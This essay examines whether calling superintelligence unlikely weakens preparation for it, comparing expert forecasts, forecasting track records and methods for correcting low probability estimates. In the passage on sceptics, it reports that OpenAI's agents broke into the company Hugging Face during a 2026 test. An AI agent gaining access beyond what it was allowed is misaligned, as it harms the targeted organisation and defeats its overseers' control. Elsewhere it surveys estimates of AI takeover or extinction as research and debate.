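# Does assigning a low probability to superintelligence hinder AI research and preparation?

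## What does it mean to say that superintelligence is unlikely?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) much more capable than humans at almost all cognitive tasks. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, told the broadcaster TVW in *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the AI field is now trying to build such a system without knowing how to do so safely. Researchers disagree about whether and when anyone will succeed, and what would happen next. Critics often argue that people who think success is unlikely leave the world unprepared. Those people reply that preparing for an improbable event wastes effort or does harm. They disagree partly because people use "unlikely" to make largely unrelated claims.

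Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, so a system can be AGI without being close to superintelligence. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Because this definition concerns effects rather than ability, a system no cleverer than an ordinary office worker might qualify if it were cheap enough to run in billions of copies. A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, given what they know. A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive, and forecasters often state it as the year by which their credence reaches 50%.

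The time between AGI and superintelligence depends largely on whether there is an intelligence explosion. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines this as AI developing more advanced AI, which in turn develops still more advanced AI, faster and better each time. The 25 researchers interviewed for the paper, from leading AI companies and universities, disagreed about whether this will happen. Because of this disagreement, an AGI timeline is a poor substitute for a superintelligence timeline. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion may put superintelligence a year or two after AGI, while someone who rejects the idea can expect AGI within the decade and still think superintelligence is remote.

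### Never, not soon, or not catastrophic

A person who calls superintelligence unlikely may mean that nobody will ever build it, that nobody will build it soon, or that it would not be catastrophic if somebody did.

Few researchers say superintelligence will never arrive. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 3.9% of them thought even AGI was unachievable, according to the Romanian technology site Playtech, in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Arguments that superintelligence is impossible can depend largely on how it is defined. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, wrote that nobody knows whether such machines are possible. A reader went further in the comments, defining superintelligence as a machine that makes no mistakes and beats humans in every problem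 area. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements unprovable, and the reader concluded that every such machine would sometimes need human help. This argument doesn't rule out a machine that just makes mistakes less often than people do. The reader granted that such a machine could outperform humans at most valuable work, and called it AGI.

Arguments that superintelligence is possible usually start from the brain. In a comment on Newport's earlier essay, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, a safety researcher who shares his doubts about large language models (LLMs, the text-trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT) argued that brains exist and work by algorithms rather than magic, so finding those algorithms and running them on faster and larger hardware would produce superintelligence. Another commenter objected that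 a purely physical process may still be too hard to engineer, since mind-reading ought to be possible in principle too and nobody seems close to it. This objection concerns how difficult superintelligence is to build, so it bears on when it might arrive and gives little support to the claim that it never will.

The claim that superintelligence won't come soon is much more common. Someone can hold this view and still be almost certain that superintelligence will come eventually. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects many versions of the claim. Some sceptics put superintelligence hundreds or thousands of years away and conclude that working on it today is a waste of effort. The computer scientist Michael Littman compared designing specific safeguards to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort such arguments by the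 type of mistake they see in them, so their survey is a better guide to what sceptics argue than to how good the arguments are.

Someone can expect superintelligence to arrive without expecting a catastrophe. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who put the likelihood that things go well by default at 90%. That figure doesn't estimate whether or when anyone will build superintelligence.

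The claims combine by multiplication. The probability that superintelligence causes a catastrophe by some date is the probability that it arrives by then, times the probability of catastrophe given that it arrives:

P(catastrophe) = P(arrival) × P(catastrophe | arrival)

Suppose Anna thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving by 2050 and, if it arrives, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Ben thinks it has only a 2% chance of arriving by then but is sure it would be catastrophic. If a pollster asked them only how likely such a catastrophe is, both would answer 2% (20% × 10% for Anna and 2% × 100% for Ben).

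They should nevertheless prepare for different things. Anna expects superintelligence to arrive in twenty of a hundred possible futures, and eighteen of those to turn out at least tolerably. She therefore has reason to plan for who will own the systems, what people will live on if machines do their work, and which laws will apply. Safety engineering that lowered the chance of superintelligence being catastrophic from 10% to 5% would halve her overall risk. A ban would prevent the eighteen tolerable outcomes along with the two terrible ones, so she may hesitate over it. Ben expects no good outcome from superintelligence, so he would lose none through a ban, and he has no use for laws about living alongside it. Early warning is very valuable to him. If clear signs appeared in 2040 that superintelligence was about to arrive, and neither of them had changed their mind about the danger, his probability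 of catastrophe would rise from 2% to 100%, while Anna's would rise from 2% to 10%.

The date also matters, because two people can both give superintelligence a 20% chance by 2050 and expect different things afterwards. To one, the problem looks insoluble unless somebody gets lucky early, while to the other it looks like a century's work. A forty-year research programme on safety is far more useful to the second person, who expects superintelligence in 2120, than to the first, who expects it never to arrive if it hasn't by 2050.

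Even if superintelligence is unlikely, AI may do great harm in other ways. In MIT FutureTech's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 categories of risk. On current trajectories, they gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, meaning over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. Several of the categories they rated most severe, such as AI-enabled weapons, cyberattacks and false information, do not require superintelligence. The categories overlap, so adding the percentages together would count some risks more than once.

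### What forecasters currently say

Most published estimates concern AGI or something close to it, and the definitions differ enough to shift them by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. Under its demanding definition, set out in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

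AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed authors at leading AI venues since 2016, asks about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which is AI that can do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks separately about the full automation of labour, when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the group's fourth survey. The results were published in September 2026, but the answers were collected in December 2024, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio noted in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

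Cybernews, unusually, asked about superintelligence by name. It defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, and superintelligence as one that considerably exceeds the best human experts across a wide range of fields. The blogger Scott Alexander, who published his own forecasts in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, counts AI as AGI when it can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

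| Source and date of the answers | What has to arrive | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | AGI (90th-percentile professional) | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, as reported by Portfolio, December 2024 | HLMI (every task) | 50% by 2042 |
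| AI Impacts, as reported by Portfolio, December 2024 | Full automation of labour (every occupation) | 50% by 2098 |
| Cybernews, as reported by Playtech, October 2026 | AGI | 22.3% of respondents: exists already; 24.3%: within two years; 19.4%: three to five years |
| Cybernews, as reported by Playtech, October 2026 | Superintelligence | 5.9% of respondents: exists already; 20.6%: six to ten years; 12.7%: more than 25 years |
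| Astral Codex Ten | AGI (90% of knowledge-work jobs) | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's year of 2050 is easy to misread because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying the 80% chance of that by 50% gives about 40% for AGI by 2050, and multiplying it by 25% gives about 20% by 2039. These figures are rough because medians from separate questions do not strictly multiply. The forecasts also concern opinion as well as technology, because they predict when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, after readers objected to its treatment of a similarly framed question.

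The 56-year gap between the two AI Impacts dates is harder to explain, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, though the definitions and the wording probably contribute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's methods, lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. Only 10% of the researchers invited to the AI Impacts survey responded. The sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from.

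Recent revisions to forecasts have mostly been towards earlier dates or larger effects. In AI Impacts' surveys, the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was given a 50% chance of arriving was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports slightly shorter timelines in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Its model forecasts a narrower milestone than HLMI, the "automated coder", which is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it.

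Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, FRI's panel also raised its expectations of AI's social impact. On a scale that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10, experts now give, on average, a 24% chance that AI's impact will be at level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance that it will be at level 10. The total, 35%, is about the closest the panel comes to forecasting transformative AI.

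There is little evidence on superintelligence itself. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the FRI panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. In an older survey, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the median respondent thought it 60% likely that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of HLMI. Combined with the newer estimate of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, that implies at least a 30% chance of something like superintelligence by 2072. This calculation mixes two surveys and treats medians as one person's beliefs, so it indicates little more than the order of magnitude. Even so, most people would not call a 30% chance within half a century improbable.

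Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ in what they count as well as in their size. The median respondent in AI Impacts' fourth survey gave a 10% chance, up from 5% a year earlier, that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Scher, speaking to TVW, described this as a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all", which leaves out disempowerment. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher figures alongside his. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% with no time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within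 three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Because these estimates have such different conditions, the numbers alone don't show how far the researchers disagree.

Some experts refuse to give a number. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers answered 60–80%, others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said too little is known to give any estimate. This third group is easily mistaken for sceptics, but experts who cannot choose between 1% and 50% are not assigning a low probability.

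### The sceptics' grounds

Newport puts the burden of proof on people who expect superintelligence. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* he imagines a speaker at a bioethics conference who lectures for an hour on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would first demand to know why anyone expects one, and Newport thinks writers on superintelligence should likewise explain why they expect it, but rarely do. In the later essay he adds that many key technical innovations are missing and that larger LLMs will not supply them. He also calls the hope that models will design their own successors a trope from the 1960s that lets people avoid technical detail.

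In the comments, the safety researcher accepted much of this about LLMs but rejected the conclusion. He argued that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning the animal, and the doubters among them said it would take fifteen years instead of five, it would be sensible to talk about fences. He pressed Newport to say whether he thinks superintelligence is impossible, more than 20 years away, or possible within 20 years but still not worth discussing. The researcher thought a 50% chance of superintelligence within 20 years was reasonable and anything from 20% to 80% was defensible, but he considered 95% confidence that it would take longer far too high. Newport does not give a number for any of these positions in his essays.

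The missing innovations do not by themselves imply a long wait. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of researchers said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and 66% said that it already exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 18% gave both answers. Alexander, whose timeline is short, lists more specific reasons for later dates: training data becomes scarce near the top of human ability, current systems may never learn continuously from experience, and growth in computing power may slow around 2028. He also keeps some probability for dates after 2045, partly out of respect for Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology.

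Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown, according to TVW. He sees centralised control of AI as the biggest danger because AI will come to mediate what people read and see. Newport's commenter counts him among the experts who doubt LLMs but find superintelligence plausible within 20 years. If that is right, LeCun doubts that superintelligence would be catastrophic far more than he doubts that it will arrive.

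Neither man concludes that there is nothing to prepare for. Newport wants outside intervention in the AI companies because he thinks they are chasing a fantasy. He blames that pursuit for a break-in at the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a test in the summer of 2026, and he expects more such "cyber mayhem". Assigning superintelligence a low probability has changed what he wants to guard against, but it is not obvious that he wants fewer safeguards overall. This leaves two questions, which need different kinds of evidence. One is whether a low probability of superintelligence justifies preparing less for it. The other is whether researchers, governments and the public have prepared less because they thought it unlikely.

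## How far can a low estimate be trusted?

A low probability of superintelligence can justify preparing less only if it is roughly right. Until the forecast date has passed, people can judge the estimate only by how well forecasters have predicted AI so far and how good the reasoning behind it is.

### The record in both directions

From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast near-term events and long-term dangers and tried to persuade one another. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* evaluates forecasts on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that both groups underestimated AI progress. One question asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.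 AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Taken alone, the miss proves little, because about one in 43 events with a 2.3% chance should happen. But the same people also underestimated AI's scores on three other tests, of competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects and reading comprehension. Superforecasters had given the four actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The misses probably share a cause, since every result depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated surprises would be. General pessimism about technology doesn't explain them, because both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The median superforecaster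 expected 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

FRI's standing panel of AI experts made a similar mistake in late 2025, when it forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed, years ahead of the forecast. But a reader pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

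The best-known forecasts that expected AI progress too soon came from the field's founders. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Sceptics have good reason to remember this, because Simon knew the field as well as anyone and was wrong by decades. But people repeat these predictions because they were so wrong, so they are a poor sample of what researchers in the 1960s believed.

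A recent forecast that overestimated the pace of AI progress was off by much less. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI takes over all coding work and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group concluded that the quantities it had forecast for 2025 were moving at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. For example, it had expected AI systems to complete 85% of a set of real software repairs by mid-2025, but the best system completed 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

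If progress continued at 65% of the original pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project shifted this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. The 65% figure comes from averaging over categories of predictions. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and in a later update the group put the pace at about 70–90%. The group also graded its own predictions, and nobody can yet grade its forecast of superintelligence.

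Other forecasters did rather well over the same year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines 421 people's answers to a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. The respondents mostly expected fast progress, and half thought high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2030.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
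| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
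| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Even these enthusiasts underestimated revenue by almost half, and they overestimated how much the public would worry. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. Two people can forecast the same rapid rise in test scores for next year and still disagree by decades about superintelligence, because one of them may think the tests measure little of what a machine would need to replace a human worker.

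The 2022 tournament supports the same conclusion. FRI compared its participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either rule, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that always predicts no change will score well in most years but fail when something new arrives, as it would if superintelligence were developed.

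The recent record is therefore some reason to raise low estimates of what AI systems will be able to do within a few years. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence in 2060, and almost no evidence about whether superintelligence would be catastrophic.

### The argument that nobody can estimate the risk

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should disregard all the published probabilities of AI causing human extinction. They accept that people may make such forecasts for their own use, but hold that a state should not restrict anyone's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Forecasters whose numbers lead to a restriction therefore owe the public an explanation of how they arrived at them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three possible explanations.

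The forecaster might point to similar events in the past, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk of an accident from how often similar drivers have accidents. People have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

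Even thousands of relevant cases may not be enough for a reliable estimate. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, takes a curve that researchers had fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extends it to an attack that kills everyone. This gives a probability of 3 in a billion over 50 years, which titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The curve fits attacks across three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extension covers another seven. If the true curve bent down very slightly, the probability could be a thousand times lower.

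A good theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. Nuclear test data and some physics indicate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Together, these give a credible estimate of the probability. For AI, the nearest equivalent has been to assume that a machine needs about as much computation as a human brain and then estimate when that much will be affordable. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far shakier than the asteroid calculation, and it doesn't address control at all.

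That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. The 2022 tournament asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The upper figure for AI experts is at least a hundred times the lower figure for superforecasters. Both groups had months to persuade each other and a financial incentive to do so, but few people changed their minds. Their written reasons contained hardly any quantitative models. Narayanan and Kapoor think the participants were speculating about superintelligent AI much as everyone else does.

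The form of the question can matter more than who answers it. In a passage that titotal quotes, FRI describes asking 912 college graduates for the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100. When they answered as a percentage, the median was 2%. In a follow-up survey, FRI gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1-in-X". The median was then 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The most likely explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay near numbers one has just seen or is used to seeing. Percentages bring to mind numbers between 1 and 100, while the lightning example brings to mind very long odds. At least one of the medians must be badly wrong. The respondents were members of the public, and experts may be less easily swayed by the question's form, but a sceptic's estimate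 of one in a million deserves as much suspicion as an alarmist's 10%.

### Why a track record would hardly help

People often trust an unexplained judgement if the person behind it has usually been right. Narayanan and Kapoor devised a thought experiment to show why this fails for tail risks, meaning very harmful outcomes of low probability. Two forecasters, F and G, forecast many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance, G overestimates that chance by a factor of 10,000.

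F is clearly better than G, but their scores hardly differ. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Under the Brier rule, it depends on the squared difference between her probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F and G would have to answer on the order of a hundred million questions for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

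These numbers follow from G's minimum, ε, which here is 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on the fraction ε of questions whose true probability is below ε. On those questions, F's average advantage under the logarithmic rule is of order ε, so over the whole list it is of order ε². Individual scores vary by luck with a variance of about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a standard error of about √(0.1/N). F's advantage can be detected only when this error is well below ε², which requires N to be of order 1/ε⁴, or 10⁸. Under the Brier rule, the advantage over the whole list is of order ε³, so N has to be of order 1/ε⁶, or 10¹².

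The totals are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, and chance differences between those questions outweigh F's small advantage. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either rule, given the other assumptions. If every question also concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. A long run of questions about rare events could therefore, in principle, show that someone habitually overestimates them. But only 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions had been resolved after three years, and most of those were not about rare events.

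Underestimates are easier to expose if the event happens. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, anyone who gave it a probability of zero receives an infinite penalty, which no later forecast can offset. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that a forecaster who is unsure of a small probability scores best by answering near the top of her range, which would push published estimates up. But this incentive is weak for extinction, since nobody would be left to apply the penalty, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may not respond to it.

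They suspect that other factors also push estimates up. People who think AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. titotal adds two factors that push estimates down, which are that some people avoid frightening information and most of us expect the future to resemble the present. Nobody has measured the size of any of these effects, so they don't justify adjusting an estimate up or down.

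Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. They argue that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom, and those people cite high estimates. That principle may be sound for legislators, but it is a one-sided guide to belief, because a probability of 0.01% has no better reference class or theory behind it than one of 10%. If their argument succeeds, it leaves both estimates unsupported.

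### What ignorance does and doesn't justify

Scott Alexander uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that a new technology will turn out fine because nobody can know how it will turn out. That conclusion needs evidence of safety, which uncertainty does not provide.

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid the fallacy, because they want governments to adopt policies that help across a range of possible risks. They come closer to it when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader objected in a comment on their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

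The opposite mistake is what titotal calls "humility bias". In his example, Ed knows nothing about supervolcanoes and has to guess the probability of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. He feels it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that there won't be one, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes his guess about 700 times too high. People can have good reason to think an event very unlikely even if they don't know the details.

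The comparison with Yellowstone is limited because several of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence, while nobody is trying to cause an enormous eruption. Ed could also have noticed that such eruptions are rare in the geological record. The companies may fail, but anyone who considers their success extremely unlikely has to explain why such skilled and well-funded efforts will fail.

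Defenders of forecasting also reply that an official who avoids numbers but calls a risk negligible has still estimated it, in a form that nobody can check. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart soon after NASA launched it in 1986 against the advice of engineers. Like forecasters of superintelligence, the engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities based on expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. However, the *Challenger* engineers could examine damaged seals from earlier flights, so they had more direct evidence than anyone has about superintelligence.

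Numbers can also make disagreements easier to settle. Suppose Clara gives a 2% chance that by 2030 AI systems will run a laboratory's research without human help, and David gives it 40%. If it happens, an observer who had trusted them equally should trust David's picture of AI twenty times as much as Clara's. If Clara had said "unlikely" and David "quite possible", both could claim afterwards to have been right. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this, and they support forecasts of milestones such as test scores or economic effects because people can repeat and score them.

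So far, however, the milestones have not shown either camp to be more accurate. FRI found almost no correlation in the 2022 tournament between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risk. The questions that resolve in 2030 may be more revealing. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

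### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

Many low estimates rest on an argument, such as the claim that large language models lack something essential and that finding a replacement will take many decades. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for the possibility that an argument of this kind is mistaken. They were writing about catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and accidents in particle physics, but their formula applies to any event. Let X be the event and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

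P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term covers the case in which the argument is sound, and the second covers the case in which it has a flaw. An expert who calculates a probability of one in a billion has calculated P(X | A), which assumes the argument is sound, but everyone else wants to know P(X), which accounts for both cases.

In Ord and colleagues' example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks very solid, so a reader puts the chance of a serious flaw at only one in a thousand. She thinks the catastrophe would be unlikely even if the report were flawed, and gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance in that case. Multiplying the two gives one in a million, so the overall probability is about a thousand times the report's estimate. If the catastrophe did occur, it would be much more likely that the report was flawed than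 that a one-in-a-billion event had happened.

The same thing happens with less extreme numbers. Suppose someone argues that the risk from superintelligence over some period is 0.1%. A reader is 90% sure that the argument is sound and thinks the risk would be 10% if it were not. The reader's overall estimate is then 0.1% × 0.9 + 10% × 0.1 = 0.09% + 1% = 1.09%. More than nine-tenths of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

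To judge whether 90% is a reasonable degree of trust, Ord and colleagues looked at how often published work is flawed. One study they cite estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every biomedical journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. That is a lower bound on the share of flawed papers, since most are never retracted. Even in hospitals, where lives depend on avoiding simple mistakes, about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, around 11% of statistical results contained mistakes, mostly in rounding or transcription.

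These figures come from fields with far more data than anyone has about superintelligence, so 90% may be generous. Ord and colleagues suggest breaking the question into three parts, namely whether the underlying theory is adequate, whether the particular model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct:

P(A) = P(theory) × P(model | theory) × P(calculation)

A reader who largely accepts Newport's doubts about large language models might be 95% sure that such models cannot lead to superintelligence, 80% sure that, if they cannot, the missing inventions will take at least fifty years, and 99% sure that the arithmetic is right. Multiplying these gives about 75%, so she should allow a one-in-four chance that the case fails somewhere, even though she finds every step persuasive. The weakest step is the one about timing, which people tend to argue for least.

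A well-known forecast of AI failed at just such a step. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published Bio Anchors, a model that estimated when AGI would arrive by comparing how much computation it would need with how quickly companies were gaining access to more. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* finds her premises impressively accurate but her date twenty years too late. (Nobody agrees that AGI has arrived, so the twenty years can only measure the distance to newer forecasts.)

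The main source of error was the estimate of algorithmic progress, the improvement in software that lets developers get the same result from less computation. According to a passage from the essay that a reader quoted under a copy of the AI 2027 grading, Cotra assumed 30% a year, based largely on one paper about an easy task, when the real rate was about 200%. Over five years, growth of 30% a year multiplies the value of each unit of computation by 3.7, while growth of 200% multiplies it by 243. Cotra had said that she was least certain about this number, but readers who remembered only her date could not have known how much the date depended on it.

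Low estimates are especially unreliable when they come from multiplying the probabilities of many steps. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. As titotal recounts, Silver divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each one, which comes to about 1.6%. Trump won the nomination. Silver's calculation treated the stages as independent, but they probably weren't, since a candidate who survives one has shown strengths that help him in the next. If the chance had been 50% for the first stage and 80% for each of the other five, the result would have been about 16%. Arguments that superintelligence would need one unlikely breakthrough after another have the same weakness, because whatever produced the first breakthrough might make the later ones easier.

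The formula also covers claims that superintelligence is impossible. If an argument proves that superintelligence cannot exist, P(X | A) is zero, but P(X) is still above zero unless the proof is certain to be sound. *Probing the Improbable* uses the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, as its main test case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. If that number is right, everyone can safely ignore the danger. But no human argument is reliable to one part in 10⁴⁰, so the real probability depends almost entirely on how much one trusts the physics.

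### The guess inside the formula

An obvious objection is that P(X | not A) is itself a guess. Ord and colleagues admit that it is usually even harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor extend the objection to all forecasting. They argue that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, or the risk if it is, so anyone who corrects for model error has to guess. The result does depend heavily on the guess. In each row of the table below, the argument's estimate of the risk is 0.1%.

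| Confidence that the argument is sound | Total if the risk is otherwise 1% | Total if it is otherwise 10% | Total if it is otherwise 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.11% | 0.20% | 0.60% |
| 90% | 0.19% | 1.09% | 5.09% |
| 50% | 0.55% | 5.05% | 25.05% |

The formula shows what else a person must believe to hold a low estimate, although someone could get almost any answer by choosing the last input to suit. Anyone who wants to keep the total below 0.2%, while admitting a 10% chance that their argument is wrong, must also believe that the risk would be at most 1.1% if the argument failed. That usually requires a second reason for thinking superintelligence unlikely, one that holds even if the first fails. A sceptic who has only one reason and can't say what he would believe without it has an incomplete estimate.

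In these examples, correcting for possible mistakes in an argument always raises the risk, even though a mistake could just as well mean that the risk is lower than the argument claims. Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is already extremely low, practically any alternative is higher. The same reasoning lowers estimates close to 100%, so a person who is 99.9% sure that superintelligence will arrive by 2040 has equal reason to be less certain.

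Correcting for the chance that the argument is wrong makes little difference to moderate estimates. If someone argues for a 5% chance of superintelligence within twenty years, is 90% sure of the argument and would say 30% without it, the corrected estimate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30%, or 7.5%. That change is unlikely to affect anyone's plans. The correction matters most to people who use a probability such as one in a million as a reason to stop thinking about the subject.

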